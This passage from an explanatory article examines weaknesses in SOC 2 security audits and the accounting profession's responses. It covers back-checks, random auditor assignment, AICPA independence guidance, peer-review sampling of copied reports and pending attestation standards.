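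Back-checks would be the easiest to copy because they don't require changing how vendors choose auditors. A second firm could export the login settings again or ask the penetration testers to confirm that they wrote the report. It would have more trouble checking whether a manager reviewed access rights last March or just clicked "approve". The second firm should also do its checks soon after the first, because a system may change in the meantime and make an honest auditor look wrong.

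Random assignment is harder because ordinary buyers lack the power of Gujarat's regulator, which could shut down a plant that refused its auditor. Even CMMC, the Pentagon's program, lets contractors choose and pay their assessors. A registry such as STAR could require random assignment for a special badge, but vendors would accept it only if enough buyers demanded the badge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit large software companies.

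Buyers would also have to act on what the auditors found. Gujarat's moderately dirty plants had little reason to clean up because they faced little punishment. If buyers accept reports with failed controls as readily as clean ones, better audits will make the reports more accurate but may not make vendors more secure.

### The accounting profession's response

American accountants have so far let clients keep choosing and paying their auditors, and have tried to supervise the arrangement better. Some had complained about quick SOC 2 reports before the allegations against Delve. In *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026), Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five such reports were "all exactly the same" apart from the client's logo. O'Brien and the other critics quoted there work for firms that compete with the cheap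 providers, but their complaint is easy to test by comparing the reports.

The AICPA, which publishes the journal, followed with *FAQs* (2026) on software tools in SOC 2 examinations in March, and with an ethics paper, *Business arrangements with SOC tool providers* (2026), in April. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence:

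- The auditor depends on one toolmaker for most of its clients.
- The toolmaker sells the audit as part of a package and sets the fee or the deadline.
- The auditor has to pay the toolmaker for access to evidence.

The article also warns that promises of a "clean audit" may break the profession's advertising rules, even when the toolmaker makes them. If safeguards can't remove a serious threat, the auditor must decline or end the work. Clearer guidance on independence took effect on June 15, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

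The main check on audit firms is peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of their work about every three years. In May, the AICPA told these reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, should often compare about five engagements, according to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer may find that the work didn't meet professional standards. From June 1, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work. Experts re-examine some of the reviewers' conclusions.

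Comparing a firm's reports with each other is a direct check for the pattern alleged at Delve. The reviewer can find a match only if the sample includes at least two copied reports. If half of a firm's reports are copies of one template, five random picks will include at least two of them 81% of the time. If a tenth are copies, the chance is only 8%. A firm could use a language model to vary the wording, so reviewers need to compare the reported results and sample sizes as well as the sentences.

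Peer review also has gaps in its coverage. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, looked up 261 firms that issue SOC 2 reports. Of these, 193 had a public pass, 7 had passed with deficiencies and 4 had failed. Another 31 had kept their results private, 17 had reviews more than three years old and 9 had never had one. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which sells compliance software and recommends auditors to its customers, but anyone can look up the same records. Results are confidential by default, so a private result doesn't mean that the firm failed, but a buyer has to ask for it.

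In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a podcast interview with Amato (2026), the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki said that most SOC reports are done properly, but acknowledged that some signers may not have enrolled in peer review or may not be licensed accountants. Such signers are breaking state law, but a peer reviewer will never see their files. Peer reviewers also mainly read an auditor's records, whereas Gujarat's back-checkers went to the plant and measured the pollution again. An auditor who invented test results with enough variety might satisfy a peer reviewer but would have more trouble with a back-check.

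Changes to the underlying standards will take longer. The AICPA's standards board published drafts in February and March that would require auditors to examine the reliability of evidence more closely and to consider the risk of fraud. The board received 23 comments by the June 30 deadline and discussed them in August, but had issued no final standard by August 22, according to *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) by Bright Defense, a firm that helps companies prepare for audits. The drafts wouldn't change the SOC 2 criteria, though KPMG expects separate updates to those criteria to cover AI. If the board keeps its proposed date, the new standards will apply to audits that begin on or after June 15, 2029.
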